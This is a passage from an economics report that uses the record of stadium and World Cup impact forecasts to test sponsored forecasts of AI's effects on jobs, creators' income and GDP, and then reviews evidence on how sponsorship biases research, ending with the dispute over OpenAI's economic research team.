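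This method accounts for substitution and crowding out automatically. If residents eat at the stadium instead of in restaurants, the stadium's extra sales and the restaurants' lost sales cancel out in the city's total. But the method depends on finding cities that would otherwise have developed in the same way, and on nothing else unusual happening at the same time.

In 1990 Robert Baade and Richard Dye studied nine metropolitan areas using regression analysis, which separates the effects of several factors. They found that stadiums and teams frequently had no significant effect on income, and sometimes had a negative effect on a city's development relative to its region. In 1999 Dennis Coates and Brad Humphreys published a larger study of 37 metropolitan areas from 1969 to 1994, comparing income per person as teams arrived and left and as venues opened. They found that professional sport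 had no effect on income growth, and that some teams appeared to reduce the level of income.

Bradbury and colleagues reviewed the research again in 2023, giving most weight to recent studies with better methods and more local data. They conclude that stadiums have little or no measurable effect on the surrounding economy, and that the usual subsidies exceed any benefits. One reason is that stadiums are empty most of the time. A typical American football venue hosts about 20 events a year, and a baseball park hosts 84.

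The results for big events are similar. Philip Porter examined six Super Bowls, starting with one in 1979, and found no increase in the host areas' taxable sales over earlier years without the game. The National Football League typically claimed a benefit of about $400 million. Baade and Victor Matheson estimated that a Super Bowl was associated with 537 extra jobs, worth about $32 million. They also found that taxable sales were on average nearly $30 million lower than expected for three baseball All-Star Games in California, although Major League Baseball put the benefit of such a game at $75 million.

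Before the 1996 Olympics, forecasters predicted that the Games would bring Georgia $5.1 billion in economic activity and 77,000 jobs. Baade and Matheson found a gain of between $440 million and $1.7 billion in Atlanta, so even their upper estimate was a third of the forecast. They found a gain of about $100 million from the 1984 Games in Los Angeles.

Matheson (2018) writes in *Point/Counterpoint* that some economists joke about finding a stadium's true impact by moving the decimal point in the consultants' number one place to the left. That rule fits the Super Bowl and the lower estimate for Atlanta, but not the upper estimate.

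Matheson also gives the best reason to be cautious about findings of no effect. A large metropolitan area's economy can exceed $100 billion a year, and ordinary fluctuations easily hide a gain of $50 million. In a later study of the Super Bowl, he and Baade could not have detected an effect smaller than about $300 million. Their result is strong evidence against the league's figure of $400 million, but they could not have distinguished a gain of $100 million from none. More recently, researchers have looked at smaller areas and shorter periods, where a real effect would be easier to detect.

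### Civic pride, amenity value and stadium districts

Matheson argues, without defending the consultants' forecasts, that the best subsidy may be larger than zero, because a team brings benefits that don't appear in income or tax records. Some people who never buy a ticket still enjoy following the local team, feel proud of it, or like knowing they could go to a game.

Economists estimate the value of civic pride by asking residents what they would pay to keep a team. In Pittsburgh, the answers totaled $17–48 million for the Penguins ice hockey team, on top of what people spent going to games. The team's new arena cost $321 million, of which the public paid about $130 million, so civic pride could justify roughly a quarter of the subsidy. A survey about the Minnesota Vikings football team produced a much higher estimate of $440 million, close to the $498 million of public money in its stadium.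 But the same researchers had earlier estimated only $114 million for residents of Minneapolis. Respondents don't have to pay the amounts they give, and the results can vary a good deal with the survey's design.

Economists also use house prices to measure amenity value, the pleasure of living in a place that has a team. Carlino and Coulson found that buyers paid 8% more for homes in cities with a National Football League team. Coates, Humphreys and Andrew Zimbalist showed that this result didn't hold up when they changed the statistical model. The evidence that prices rise close to a venue is better, but part of that rise may reflect demand that moved from other neighbourhoods. Bradbury and colleagues accept that the social benefits exist but judge them too small to justify the subsidies governments pay.

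Supporters of stadium districts argue that a modern downtown venue can attract restaurants, flats and offices, whereas older stadiums often stood alone in large car parks. In San Diego, the owner of the Padres baseball team promised heavy investment around Petco Park in exchange for a subsidy, and a lively district did grow up there. It's much less clear how much of this building would otherwise have happened elsewhere in San Diego. Matheson acknowledges this but says a city may have good reasons to prefer growth in its centre. A suburb can also gain at its neighbours' expense, as Arlington in Texas does when fans from all over the Dallas area spend money at its stadiums.

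These are reasonable arguments for a local government to consider, but they don't support a forecast that the region as a whole will become richer. Bradbury and colleagues find that the newer districts have been no better as public investments than older projects. Mark Rosentraub, who is sympathetic to well-planned districts, examined 58 baseball and football stadiums and found that only six had clearly paid off financially for the governments that subsidised them.

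### The 2026 World Cup

Before the 2026 football World Cup in the United States, Canada and Mexico, FIFA (2025), the sport's governing body, announced that the tournament could add up to $40.9 billion to world GDP, including $17.2 billion in the United States, where it could create 185,000 full-time jobs. FIFA called OpenEconomics, the consultancy that produced the figures, "an independent body", but *The 80-billion-dollar mirage* (Fett, 2026) points out that FIFA commissioned the work together with the World Trade Organization.

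FIFA's president, Gianni Infantino, preferred a figure of about $80 billion, which he attributed to the World Trade Organization. That figure is gross output, which counts every sale along the supply chain. If a restaurant buys $30 of ingredients and sells the meal for $100, gross output is $130, although the customer spent only $100.

FIFA estimated total spending on the tournament at $13.9 billion (Fortune, 2026). Tourists account for $7.5 billion of that and FIFA for $3.8 billion, according to a Bangkok Bank note (Eiamsoonthonchai, 2026). The forecast gross output is nearly six times the spending, and the forecast GDP nearly three times. A high multiplier is easier to justify for the whole world than for one city, because money spent in a city can leave it. But at the world scale, almost all of the spending replaces other spending, since a Dutch fan who spends $5,000 in Dallas has $5,000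 less to spend elsewhere. Fett adds that OpenEconomics left out crowding out and assumed that foreign visitors would stay for ten days and spend about $500 a day.

Other forecasters expected much less. Allianz Trade's *From kickoff to cash flow* put the gain at $9 billion of GDP for all of North America, about half of FIFA's figure for the United States alone. Its estimate of tourist spending allowed for crowding out. Boston Consulting Group's *Summary* (2018), written for the committee bidding to host the tournament, forecast just over $5 billion of extra activity in the three countries. The bid committee was also an interested party, so forecasts commissioned by interested parties differed widely for the same event.

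Good measurements of the national effect are not yet available. TPI Media Group reported that, two months after the final, nobody had published a nationwide calculation to compare with FIFA's forecast. Wilson Center's *World Cup 2026* predicts that the exact impact will remain hard to assess for years. Even $17.2 billion is less than 0.1% of American GDP, so national statistics may never show whether the forecast was right. Evidence from hotels and individual cities is more useful.

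*How the 2026 FIFA World Cup Changed US Hotel Markets*, by the consultancy HVS, is the most careful hotel study so far. It estimates what hotels in the 11 American host cities would have earned in the match weeks without the tournament, using 2025 figures adjusted for the trend in each city. By this measure, the World Cup added about $680 million in room revenue. The research firm Tourism Economics had forecast nearly $900 million, but according to Columbia Gorge News, that forecast covered the whole tournament, not only the match weeks. The shortfall of about a quarter is small by the standards of earlier events, and part of it may come from this difference in coverage.

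New York accounted for half the gain, with $339 million. In late June, the Hotel Association of New York City's *World Cup Hotel Numbers Still Far Behind Projections* (2026) had cut its estimate for the city from $250–300 million to $100–150 million. If HVS is right, the association's original forecast was too low and the revised one was even further off.

Hotels earned more mainly by raising prices. In Atlanta, the average room rate on one match day was 23% higher than a year earlier while occupancy fell by 4%, according to Skift. Higher prices for the same number of guests do little for cleaners and receptionists, and much of the extra profit may go to owners elsewhere. Some cities did better. Arlington's hotels took $31 million in June, beating their previous monthly record of $23 million, CoStar reports.

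The New York and New Jersey organisers announced in August that the World Cup had generated $3.5 billion, beating their forecast of $3.3 billion. *New York metro area touts $3.5 billion impact from World Cup* (Gioino, 2026) explains that the organisers' study, by Tourism Economics, began with $1.9 billion of direct spending and scaled this up to include later rounds of spending, a multiplier of about 1.8. The study came out after the event but used the same method as a forecast, because nobody compared the region's economy with what it would have been without the matches.

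The hotel figures show how much this can matter. Brown (2026) reports in *World Cup study puts US$1.9bn direct-spending figure under spotlight* that the organisers' total includes about $653 million for lodging. That is nearly twice the additional room revenue that HVS found in New York. The areas and dates may not match exactly, but a gross figure would be expected to exceed a net one. Tourism Economics belongs to Oxford Economics, whose April briefing, *World Cup host cities in the US* (2026), predicted that World Cup tourism would mostly displace existing tourism. The organisers also left out the public cost, which Gioino puts at about $245 million.

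Kansas City offers the clearest comparison between a forecast and tax records. Its sports commission forecast that the World Cup would have an impact of $652.6 million. Tony's Kansas City's *Fact Check* (2026), a local blog post, quotes an analysis of Missouri sales tax data that found receipts for June and July were $8.1 million, or 13.5%, higher than in 2025. But receipts were already running 6.8% ahead before the tournament, so the World Cup explains only about $4 million of the increase. At a local tax rate of 5%, which the journalist Dave Helling uses in Tony's Kansas City's *Newsflash* (2026), $4 million in tax would mean about $80 million of extra sales, roughly an eighth of the forecast.

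This comparison is a little unfair to the forecasters. The tax records don't cover match tickets, which Missouri exempted from sales tax, and some visitors spent money elsewhere in the metropolitan area. But part of the $80 million may only have moved from one month to another. Restaurant taxes were about $1.1 million above trend from June to August, then fell by 6.7% in September and October.

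## Applying the stadium tests to AI forecasts

Anyone with access to Missouri's tax records could check Kansas City's World Cup forecast within months. PMP Strategy's forecast of composers' losses runs to 2028 and PwC's growth forecast to 2030, so nobody can yet compare either with the outcome. But Crompton and other critics found many of the faults in stadium studies by examining the consultants' methods, and readers can do the same with AI forecasts now.

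### Gross and net effects

Forecasters of AI's benefits can mistake substitution for a gain, just as a consultant does by counting local families' spending at a stadium. Suppose a law firm uses AI to answer clients faster and wins £1 million of business from a slower rival. The firm's revenue rises by £1 million, but the economy gains only the value of the time saved and the quicker service. Someone who asked AI users how much extra they had earned and added up the answers would count the whole £1 million as a gain to the economy.

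PwC largely avoided this error by simulating the whole economy, so that one firm's gain could appear as another's loss. Implement subtracted the spending that would shift from other information technology, but only after calculating its headline figure. The A$115 billion forecast for Australia includes the value of the hours that AI frees but doesn't subtract the cost of the AI, and Public First's forecast for Google leaves out some of the losers. Someone who saw only the headlines couldn't tell which of these forecasts came closest to a net effect.

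Money can also leave a country, as ticket revenue leaves a city. The UK government reports that companies headquartered abroad earned 52% of the British AI sector's revenue in 2024. Much of that money stays in Britain as wages and taxes, but the profits belong to foreign owners. GDP includes those profits if the companies earn them in Britain, so Microsoft's forecast of £550 billion in extra GDP could overstate what British residents would gain.

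Substitution needs different treatment in studies of creators' losses. When a shop replaces human music with AI tracks, composers lose royalties and the shop saves money. In a forecast for the whole economy, the two would largely cancel out. But CISAC's 24% figure is about composers, for whom the loss is real, so it would be unfair to dismiss it as mere substitution. It is fairer to ask whether the consultants also counted what composers might gain from licences, cheaper production and new demand.

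PMP Strategy counted no income from new licences. CISAC is fairly open about this, describing the losses as those expected "under current conditions", but licence income could change the forecast considerably. PMP Strategy expects AI music to bring in about €11.4 billion on streaming and song-generating services in 2028, and estimates that music creators receive about 8.2% of streaming revenue today. If the services paid creators the same share of their revenue from AI music, creators would receive about €0.93 billion, enough to offset the €0.9 billion that PMP Strategy expects them to lose from streaming. Developers would probably resist paying as much for training material as streaming services pay for finished songs. At a quarter of that share, creators would receive about €0.23 billion.

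Income from licensing deals so far seems likely to offset a modest share of creators' forecast losses. The UK government cites about 14 major licensing deals in 2024 with content companies whose parent is British. All the money came from four American AI companies, so the deals brought income into the country, but it's often unclear whether any of it reached individual freelancers. The government puts the worldwide market for all AI training data at £2.2 billion, well below the €4 billion a year that CISAC expects creators to lose in music alone.

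Creators may also earn more by using AI themselves. The cultural economist Ruth Towse, in *Cost Benefit Analysis, copyright law and AI*, cites a survey in which people in the creative industries said that just under 20% of their revenue already came from generative AI. They expected the share to more than double within ten years. Some of this income isn't new, because a designer who now uses AI on a commission might have won it anyway. Stadium forecasts have the same problem when they count spending by visitors who were already in town.

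A net figure can also hide losses within a group. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) cites research on freelance websites in which demand for writing and translation fell by 20–50%, while demand for skills such as chatbot development held steady or rose. Adding these changes together would give the correct net effect for freelancers as a whole, but few translators can quickly become programmers. A study of creators should therefore report the net effect for each occupation as well as the total.

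### What would have happened without AI

In PMP Strategy's baseline, music royalties grow by about 6% a year. Royalties were €8.5 billion in both 2018 and 2021, then rose by 28% in 2022 and 9% in 2023 as the industry recovered from the pandemic. Extending the trend from 2018 to 2021 would have given a forecast of no growth, while extending the trend from 2021 to 2023 would have given 18% a year. Six per cent is a reasonable choice between these extremes, but the recent data don't show whether it is right.

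Even if creators collect €12.0 billion in 2028, the amount PMP Strategy's forecast implies, the size of the loss would still depend on the baseline.

| Yearly growth without AI | Royalties in 2028 without AI | AI's effect if creators collect €12.0 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | €11.8 billion | Gain of 2% |
| 2% | €13.0 billion | Loss of 8% |
| 3.5% | €14.0 billion | Loss of 14% |
| 6% (PMP Strategy) | €15.8 billion | Loss of 24% |
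| 8% | €17.3 billion | Loss of 31% |

CISAC could announce that its forecast had come true while an AI company pointed out that creators were earning slightly more than in 2023, and both would be quoting the royalty accounts correctly.

We could learn more from a more extreme result. If creators collected €15 billion, a 24% loss would require a baseline of nearly €20 billion. Revenue would have had to grow about 11% a year without AI, which is hard to believe, so the forecast would probably have been wrong. If they collected only €9 billion, even the zero-growth baseline would imply a 24% loss, although something other than AI might have caused it.

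Forecasts of growth have the same weakness. PwC expected world GDP to reach $114 trillion in 2030 without further advances in AI. If it reaches $120 trillion in the same prices, AI will have added about 5% by PwC's baseline. But if the economy would otherwise have grown by 2.5% a year instead of PwC's 3%, the baseline would be $106 trillion and AI would have added 13%, close to PwC's top estimate. Once the results are in, those who predicted losses for creators therefore have an incentive to choose a high baseline, which makes the losses look larger, while those who predicted gains from AI have an incentive to choose a low one.

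Officials handled this better in the British copyright assessment. They compared each policy with two baselines, one in which the market for AI licences stays small and one in which it expands because of court rulings, foreign laws or better tools for blocking copying. They also cited a projection that the creative industries could add £60 billion a year to output by 2035, and noted that the projection extends past trends and leaves out AI.

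### From exposure to lost jobs

Forecasters in both camps often begin with how exposed jobs are to AI. The most widely used ratings, by Eloundou and colleagues, count a task as exposed if AI could cut the time it takes by at least half, though someone still has to spend the remaining time. According to Cohere's *The future of work debate has an evidence problem* (2026), Eloundou and colleagues found that 80% of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to language models, and 19% have at least half. Cohere, itself an AI developer, warns that the 80% "is not a forecast".

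A hypothetical bookkeeping firm has 100 staff who spend half their hours on tasks exposed to AI. A headline could read "AI threatens 50% of the firm's work". If AI halves the time these tasks take, it saves 25% of the firm's hours. If cost and reliability limit the firm to 40% of that saving, it saves 10% of its hours and could do its current work with 90 people. If it then lowers its prices and attracts 6% more work from people who used to do without a bookkeeper, it needs about 95 staff. If it attracts 15% more work, it needs 103 or 104 and has to hire.

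Links between tasks make the result even harder to predict. In *Messy Jobs*, a 2026 book quoted in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that most jobs are bundles of tasks that must be done together. Radiologists, for example, not only find abnormalities on scans but also check patients' histories, decide what is urgent and take responsibility for the report. Ten years ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. He was much closer to being right about the technology than about the job. More than 500 AI imaging products now have US regulatory clearance, yet radiologists are in short supply, partly because the population is ageing.

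Radiology is only one case, and may be unusually favourable for workers. Subtitling, for example, is easier to separate from the rest of film production. AI's reliability can also change quickly. If AI gets each step of a ten-step job right 95% of the time, and mistakes are independent, it completes the whole job correctly only 60% of the time, so a person has to check everything. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds 95% of the time. A small technical improvement could therefore lead an employer to automate a whole job after years in which exposure to AI had caused no job losses.

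Palagashvili told a US Senate committee that about 95% of companies using AI had so far reported no change in their total employment. This is good evidence that exposure to AI doesn't automatically lead to job losses. But the figure counts companies, not workers, so large cuts at a few big employers would barely affect it.

Exposure is still of some use despite the missing steps. Cohere describes a study using up-to-date ratings of AI's abilities, in which a 10-point rise in an occupation's exposure goes with a 5.6 to 8.5 percentage point fall in employment. That link, if other researchers confirm it, would be much stronger than the older ratings have shown. But Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* warns that most such studies cannot separate AI from everything else affecting the economy.

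Some writers skip the steps altogether. Senator Bernie Sanders's minority staff on the HELP Committee asked ChatGPT which tasks in official job descriptions AI and automation could perform. Their report, *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), said the technology could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, including 89% of fast food and counter jobs. It treats tasks that a machine could do as jobs that the machine could replace.

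Towse, a critic of economic forecasts, also makes this mistake. She reproduces an estimate that £34.2 billion of the British creative industries' output in 2030, or 22% of the total, would be exposed to AI, and writes that exposure "represents costs due to AI". But a company can be exposed to competition from AI and still keep its customers. She later misstates the exposed amount as 22% of the £34.2 billion, which would be only £7.5 billion.

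PMP Strategy made a similar unsupported assumption when it estimated the royalties that screenwriters and translators in film and television would lose. It set the cannibalisation rates, 19% and 41%, equal to the share of the market it expected AI to win. This assumes that every euro of AI work replaces a euro of human work. But some AI subtitles will be for videos whose makers would never have paid a translator.

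### When an AI model judges what AI can do

TechEquity, an American advocacy group, reviewed 28 studies that news articles and opinion pieces often cite, and published the results in *White-Collar Bloodbath or AI-Washing?* (2026). An online summary, TechEquity's *AI & Jobs*, sorts the studies by their conclusions:

| Conclusion | Studies |
|---|---|
| AI is causing, or will cause, significant displacement | 13 |
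| Unclear whether, when or how AI will displace jobs | 13 |
| New jobs will offset any displacement | 2 |

In at least seven of the first 13, researchers used an AI model to decide whether AI could perform each task. Some used the same model whose abilities they were studying. TechEquity argues that researchers who rely on exposure make three doubtful assumptions: that AI models or non-experts can judge real work, that a job is a collection of separate tasks, and that employers will replace workers whenever AI can do their tasks.

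TechEquity has its own stake in this argument. It wants workers and policymakers to see job losses as company decisions that people can resist, and weak evidence for inevitable displacement helps its case. It also judged for itself which studies were most rigorous, and its sample shows what the media cite, which may differ from what most economists find. It describes exposure inaccurately, saying that researchers ask whether AI could do a task as well as an expert, when the best-known ratings are based on how much time AI would save. Its count is still useful because it lists the studies, so anyone can check how it classified each one.

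It is reasonable to use an AI model as a judge, but different models give very different answers. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* notes that GPT-4 supplied the ratings in the most cited index, and calls it "perfectly defensible" to have a model classify thousands of tasks. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three newer models the same tasks and instructions, and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Michelle Yin reports that the share of occupations with high exposure ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on the model.

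Yin also writes there that higher exposure predicted job losses under one model's ratings and job gains under another's. But in the research paper's comparison of American counties, only the negative result was statistically significant, so the second model's ratings showed no clear effect in either direction.

The most detailed test comes from Britain. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked nine models from three companies how far AI could help with 44 tasks in each of 25 groups of occupations. They weighted the answers by how important workers said each task was in their own jobs. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. The cut-off exaggerates the disagreement, since a model that scores many office jobs at 0.48 will produce a far smaller share than one that scores them at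 0.52. But a headline figure doesn't show how many jobs score close to the cut-off.

The nine models agreed much more closely on the order of the jobs, with correlations between their rankings ranging from 0.74 to 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement). Exposure ratings are therefore a fairly good guide to which jobs AI could affect most, but a poor guide to how many jobs it could affect. Forecasts of total jobs or GDP depend on that number. The £550 billion estimate that Public First produced for Microsoft, for example, starts from GPT-4's ratings, and another model's ratings might have led to a very different figure.

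Records of how people use AI remove the need for a judge, but they have their own bias. Yin and Ogut (2026) show in *Who Uses AI?* that exposure scores based on these records partly reflect who uses each service. Switching from one service's records to another's, with everything else the same, changed the estimated effect on employment since ChatGPT's release by a factor of 1.9. Records from the consumer and business versions of one company's service gave estimated effects in opposite directions.

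### Who sets the deciding assumption

In most of these forecasts, one or two inputs largely determine the result. The table shows who chose them and whether the forecasters published alternatives.

| Forecast | Deciding assumption | Who chose it | Alternatives published | Figure in the headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMP Strategy for CISAC | Cannibalisation rates | Consultants, with CISAC and its member societies | None | The only one |
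| Goldmedia | Share of revenue that AI replaces | Consultants, using expert interviews and the societies' data | None; "up to" in some places | The maximum |
| PwC | Value of better products; speed of adoption | PwC's own economists | Four results | The highest |
| Microsoft and Tech Council | Speed of adoption | The study's analysts | Three paths | The highest |
| Implement for Google | New jobs for displaced workers; spending on other technology | Consultants | Several lower results | The highest |
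| Goldman Sachs, 2025 | Workers displaced for a given productivity gain | The bank's economists | 3–14% | 6–7%, near the middle |
| OECD | Speed of adoption | The organisation's economists | 0.4–1.3 points | The whole range |

Consultants for the AI industry generally publish more alternatives than consultants for creators, but they or their clients then put the highest figure in the headline. A careful reader can use the alternatives to correct the forecast. CISAC's readers don't have any, but they can work out a rough range. If royalties would have grown by only 3.5% a year and the true rates are half of PMP Strategy's, the loss in 2028 is about €1.7 billion. With PMP Strategy's baseline and rates 50% higher, it is €5.7 billion. The published €4 billion is inside this range, but a legislator might respond differently to a loss of €1.7 billion than to one of €5.7 billion.

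Independent forecasters can also be overconfident. Acemoglu published two figures that were close together, but later corrections to single inputs would double his main result or cut it by more than a third. Towse, who had a minor role in a cost–benefit study for the British government, notes that officials often regard the method as scientific and unbiased, although analysts must choose which effects to include, how far ahead to look and how to allow for risk. Changing any of these choices can change the recommendation.

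Towse also criticises the official estimate that the British AI sector could contribute £20–90 billion in 2030. She thinks it extends two years of data, but the government took its growth rates of 10–40% a year from earlier technologies. From £12 billion in 2024, the contribution would reach £21 billion by 2030 at 10% a year and £90 billion at 40%. The range is too wide to support a precise policy, but it reflects the uncertainty much better than its midpoint would.

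### Where the comparison with stadiums fails

Economists can be confident about stadiums because cities have built so many of them, and some have been open for decades. Very few AI forecasts have known outcomes yet. Hinton's forecast for radiologists is one, but a single occupation can't show how far forecasts usually miss. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* argues that even good current data can be only a weak signal about the future.

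A stadium also has a known location, so researchers can compare its city with others. AI is reaching most industries and countries at the same time, which leaves no unaffected economy for comparison. Researchers often compare more exposed jobs with less exposed ones instead, which means they rely on the same unstable ratings as the forecasters. When Henseke and colleagues examined British job adverts, higher exposure was associated with fewer adverts after 2022 under all nine models' ratings. After they adjusted for how easily people could do each job from home, higher exposure was associated with more adverts under seven sets of ratings and slightly fewer under two. Economists may therefore still disagree about AI's effect on jobs after the forecast dates have passed.

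AI's economic effects may be much larger than a stadium's. A new baseball park mostly moves spending around without making anyone more productive, so economists have good reason to expect a net effect near zero. AI can let people produce the same output in fewer hours and use the time saved for something else. Much of that gain would remain after subtracting the activity that AI replaces.

AI also changes while forecasters are writing about it, whereas a stadium studied in 1996 works in much the same way today. Cohere cites an index on which current AI scores about 26 percentage points higher than the model behind the best-known exposure ratings. An old forecast of AI's effects can therefore be too low even if its sponsor wanted a high number. In that case, lowering it to correct for the sponsor's bias would make it less accurate.

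For these reasons, the economists' joke about moving the decimal point is a poor way to discount AI forecasts. Public First's £400 billion estimate for Google would become £40 billion, below even the £55 billion that the UK government derives from the OECD's slowest path. Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment would become 1–2%, less than half the American rate when he gave the interview. A sensible discount would have to come from the average error in many completed forecasts, and too few AI forecasts have been completed to calculate one.

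## Whether the sponsor's interest changes the result

The stadium tests can show that a forecast was bad, but independent economists make bad forecasts too. Blaming the sponsor requires evidence that the published figure would have been different if someone else had paid for the forecast.

### How a sponsor can influence a figure

Suppose an illustrators' society finds five consultancies that would honestly estimate AI's cost to its members at 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% of their income. If it hires the most pessimistic one, it will publish 25%, above the average of 15%, even though no firm changed its estimate to please the society. It could instead hire the middle firm and ask it to count only losses, which might raise that firm's estimate from 15% to 25%. It could also pay all five and publish only the highest estimate, or publish all five and put only the highest in its press release. The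 public would hear 25% in all four cases, but an investigator would need different evidence in each.

| How interest affects the figure | Evidence that would reveal it | Evidence so far on AI forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of consultant | Records of which firms the sponsor considered; the same firm's forecasts for clients with opposite interests | Google and Microsoft both hired Public First; three music societies hired Goldmedia |
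| Choice of question and assumptions | Drafts showing what changed after the client commented; a recalculation with inputs chosen by outsiders | CISAC and its member societies helped to set PMP Strategy's rates |
| Suppression of unwelcome results | A list of all the studies a sponsor began, to compare with those it published; documents from staff | Complaints by people who left OpenAI |
| Selective publicity | A comparison of the full report with the announcement | Several sponsors put the highest of their results in the headline |

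Repeat business is weak evidence of the sponsor's influence, because a client may rehire a consultancy for being agreeable or for already knowing the subject. Outsiders can prove selective publicity from public documents alone, which is probably why it is the best documented of these problems. The others may be just as common, but most of the evidence for them would be in private emails, drafts and contracts.

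### Evidence from medicine and economics

Sponsors sometimes get the research they want. Conlow, writing for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, describes how Uber paid academic economists hundreds of thousands of dollars for work that supported its campaign against regulation. Individual cases like this don't show how often sponsorship changes a result, so researchers have to compare many studies to find out.

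Medical researchers have studied this question most thoroughly. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined earlier comparisons of industry-funded and other studies of drugs and medical devices. Their review was for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. So if 50 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 industry-funded ones would do so.

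Poor methods don't seem to explain the difference. Industry-funded studies did as well as others on most standard checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. But a company can run a trial well and still favor its drug by comparing it with a weak alternative. It may also pay mainly for trials of drugs it has good reason to think will work, in which case part of the difference isn't bias.

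The review also found that written conclusions agreed with the study's own results less often in industry-funded studies than in other studies (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). This is harder to explain innocently, because testing better drugs, as companies may well do, wouldn't make a study's conclusions less faithful to its results. PwC's press release similarly left out the warning in PwC's own research.

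The closest parallel in economics comes from central banks, which do much of the research on their own policies. After the 2008 financial crisis, several of them tried quantitative easing (QE), buying bonds with newly created money to stimulate the economy. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) collected 54 studies of its effects and compared the results by where the authors worked. The estimated peak effect on output was 0.72 percentage points higher in papers written entirely by central bankers than in papers by academics, a large gap when the average estimate was 1.57%. Every central bank paper found a statistically significant effect on output, but only half of the academic papers did.

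Central bankers who reported larger effects had better careers afterwards. An estimate one standard deviation higher was associated with a rise of about half a rank on a scale of six job ranks. This result comes from only 27 people. In a survey of 24 central banks, 38% said managers always review research papers before release.

The leaders of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, opposed QE, and papers with Bundesbank authors found smaller effects on output than academic papers did. We would expect this if researchers tend to agree with their employers, whatever the employer's view. But the German evidence is statistically weak, and economists who doubt QE may prefer to work at the Bundesbank. Fabo and colleagues acknowledge that people who believe in government intervention may choose to join central banks, and they can't separate this from pressure at work.

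Weale and Wieladek (2023), two former Bank of England economists whose own papers are in the sample, challenged the main result in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*. They showed that it depends heavily on a few very large central bank estimates. When they used methods that give these estimates less weight, the gap shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. But they did confirm that central bankers describe their findings in more positive language.

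In a reply, Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2023) found that central bankers' estimates were higher than academics' throughout the range, although most of the differences were not statistically significant. The gap was widest among the highest estimates. They also found that prominent central bankers, including Ben Bernanke as chair of the US Federal Reserve, had cited many of the outliers in speeches. Both sides may therefore be right, if a typical central bank paper differs little from a typical academic one but the papers that reach the public are unusually favourable.

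In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) measured how conflicts of interest affect readers' trust in research, not whether they change the results. They described research findings to economists and 1,500 members of the American public and asked how much they trusted the findings. They then revealed a conflict of interest, varying its details at random, and asked again. Trust fell by 28% on average. A consulting fee of $10,000 reduced it by 37%, and a fee of $1 million reduced it by only 44%. Control over the data mattered more than the size of the fee. Trust fell by 52% if the company that supplied the data kept the right to review the paper, but rose by 12% if it had given up that right.

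Barrios and colleagues also estimate that a conflicted paper is worth 39% less to readers than an identical paper without the conflict. This is more than the 28% drop in trust when readers learn of a conflict, because readers already suspect that some authors have conflicts and so trust every paper a little less. In a simplified version of the calculation, trust in a paper starts at 100 and falls to 72 when readers learn of a conflict. If 39% of papers have conflicts, roughly the rate in a leading economics journal, trust in the others must be about 118 for the average to be 100. Trust in the conflicted paper, at 72, is 39% below that.

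A later ProMarket article questions the assumptions behind this measure, particularly the share of papers with conflicts. In the simplified calculation, raising that share from 10% to 70% would raise the discount from 30% to 56%.

Because Barrios and colleagues assigned the conflicts at random, they can show that learning of a conflict caused readers to lose trust, but not whether the papers deserved that loss. The 39% discount measures how much less a paper persuades its readers, not how far its authors inflated a number, so it would be a mistake to subtract it from CISAC's €4 billion or PwC's $15.7 trillion.

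Barrios and colleagues' review of medical research is more relevant to forecasts. Sponsorship made only a small difference to results in randomised trials. The difference was much larger in observational studies, where researchers have more choices to make, and someone forecasting the economy of 2030 has even more.

However, a conflict of interest doesn't always distort the result. In *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?*, DellaVigna and Hermle (2014) studied film reviews in media outlets affiliated with the studios. They found no systematic bias, either in the reviews or in which films the outlets chose to cover, and concluded that the outlets stayed honest to protect their reputations. Reputation probably restrains forecasters less, because forecasts take longer to check. PwC's 2017 forecast had 13 years to run, whereas a cinemagoer can judge a review the same evening.

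### The dispute at OpenAI

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish economic research about AI's harms, including job losses, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, resigned in September. He had co-written research on how people use ChatGPT, according to *Tom Cunningham*, his staff page at METR, the non-profit AI evaluator where he now works. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm". OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, leads the team and reports to the executive in charge of global affairs, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

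OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson told WIRED that it had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team studies disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote in an internal message that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but added that because it puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes".

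The growth of the team doesn't answer the complaint, since a larger team could publish more papers and still hold back the unwelcome ones. In his message, Kwon may have been asking researchers either to propose solutions along with the problems or to say less about the problems. But the accusation relies largely on anonymous sources, and neither eWeek nor Gizmodo identifies a finished paper that OpenAI blocked. The accusation is credible evidence of pressure on researchers, but it doesn't show that OpenAI changed any particular figure.

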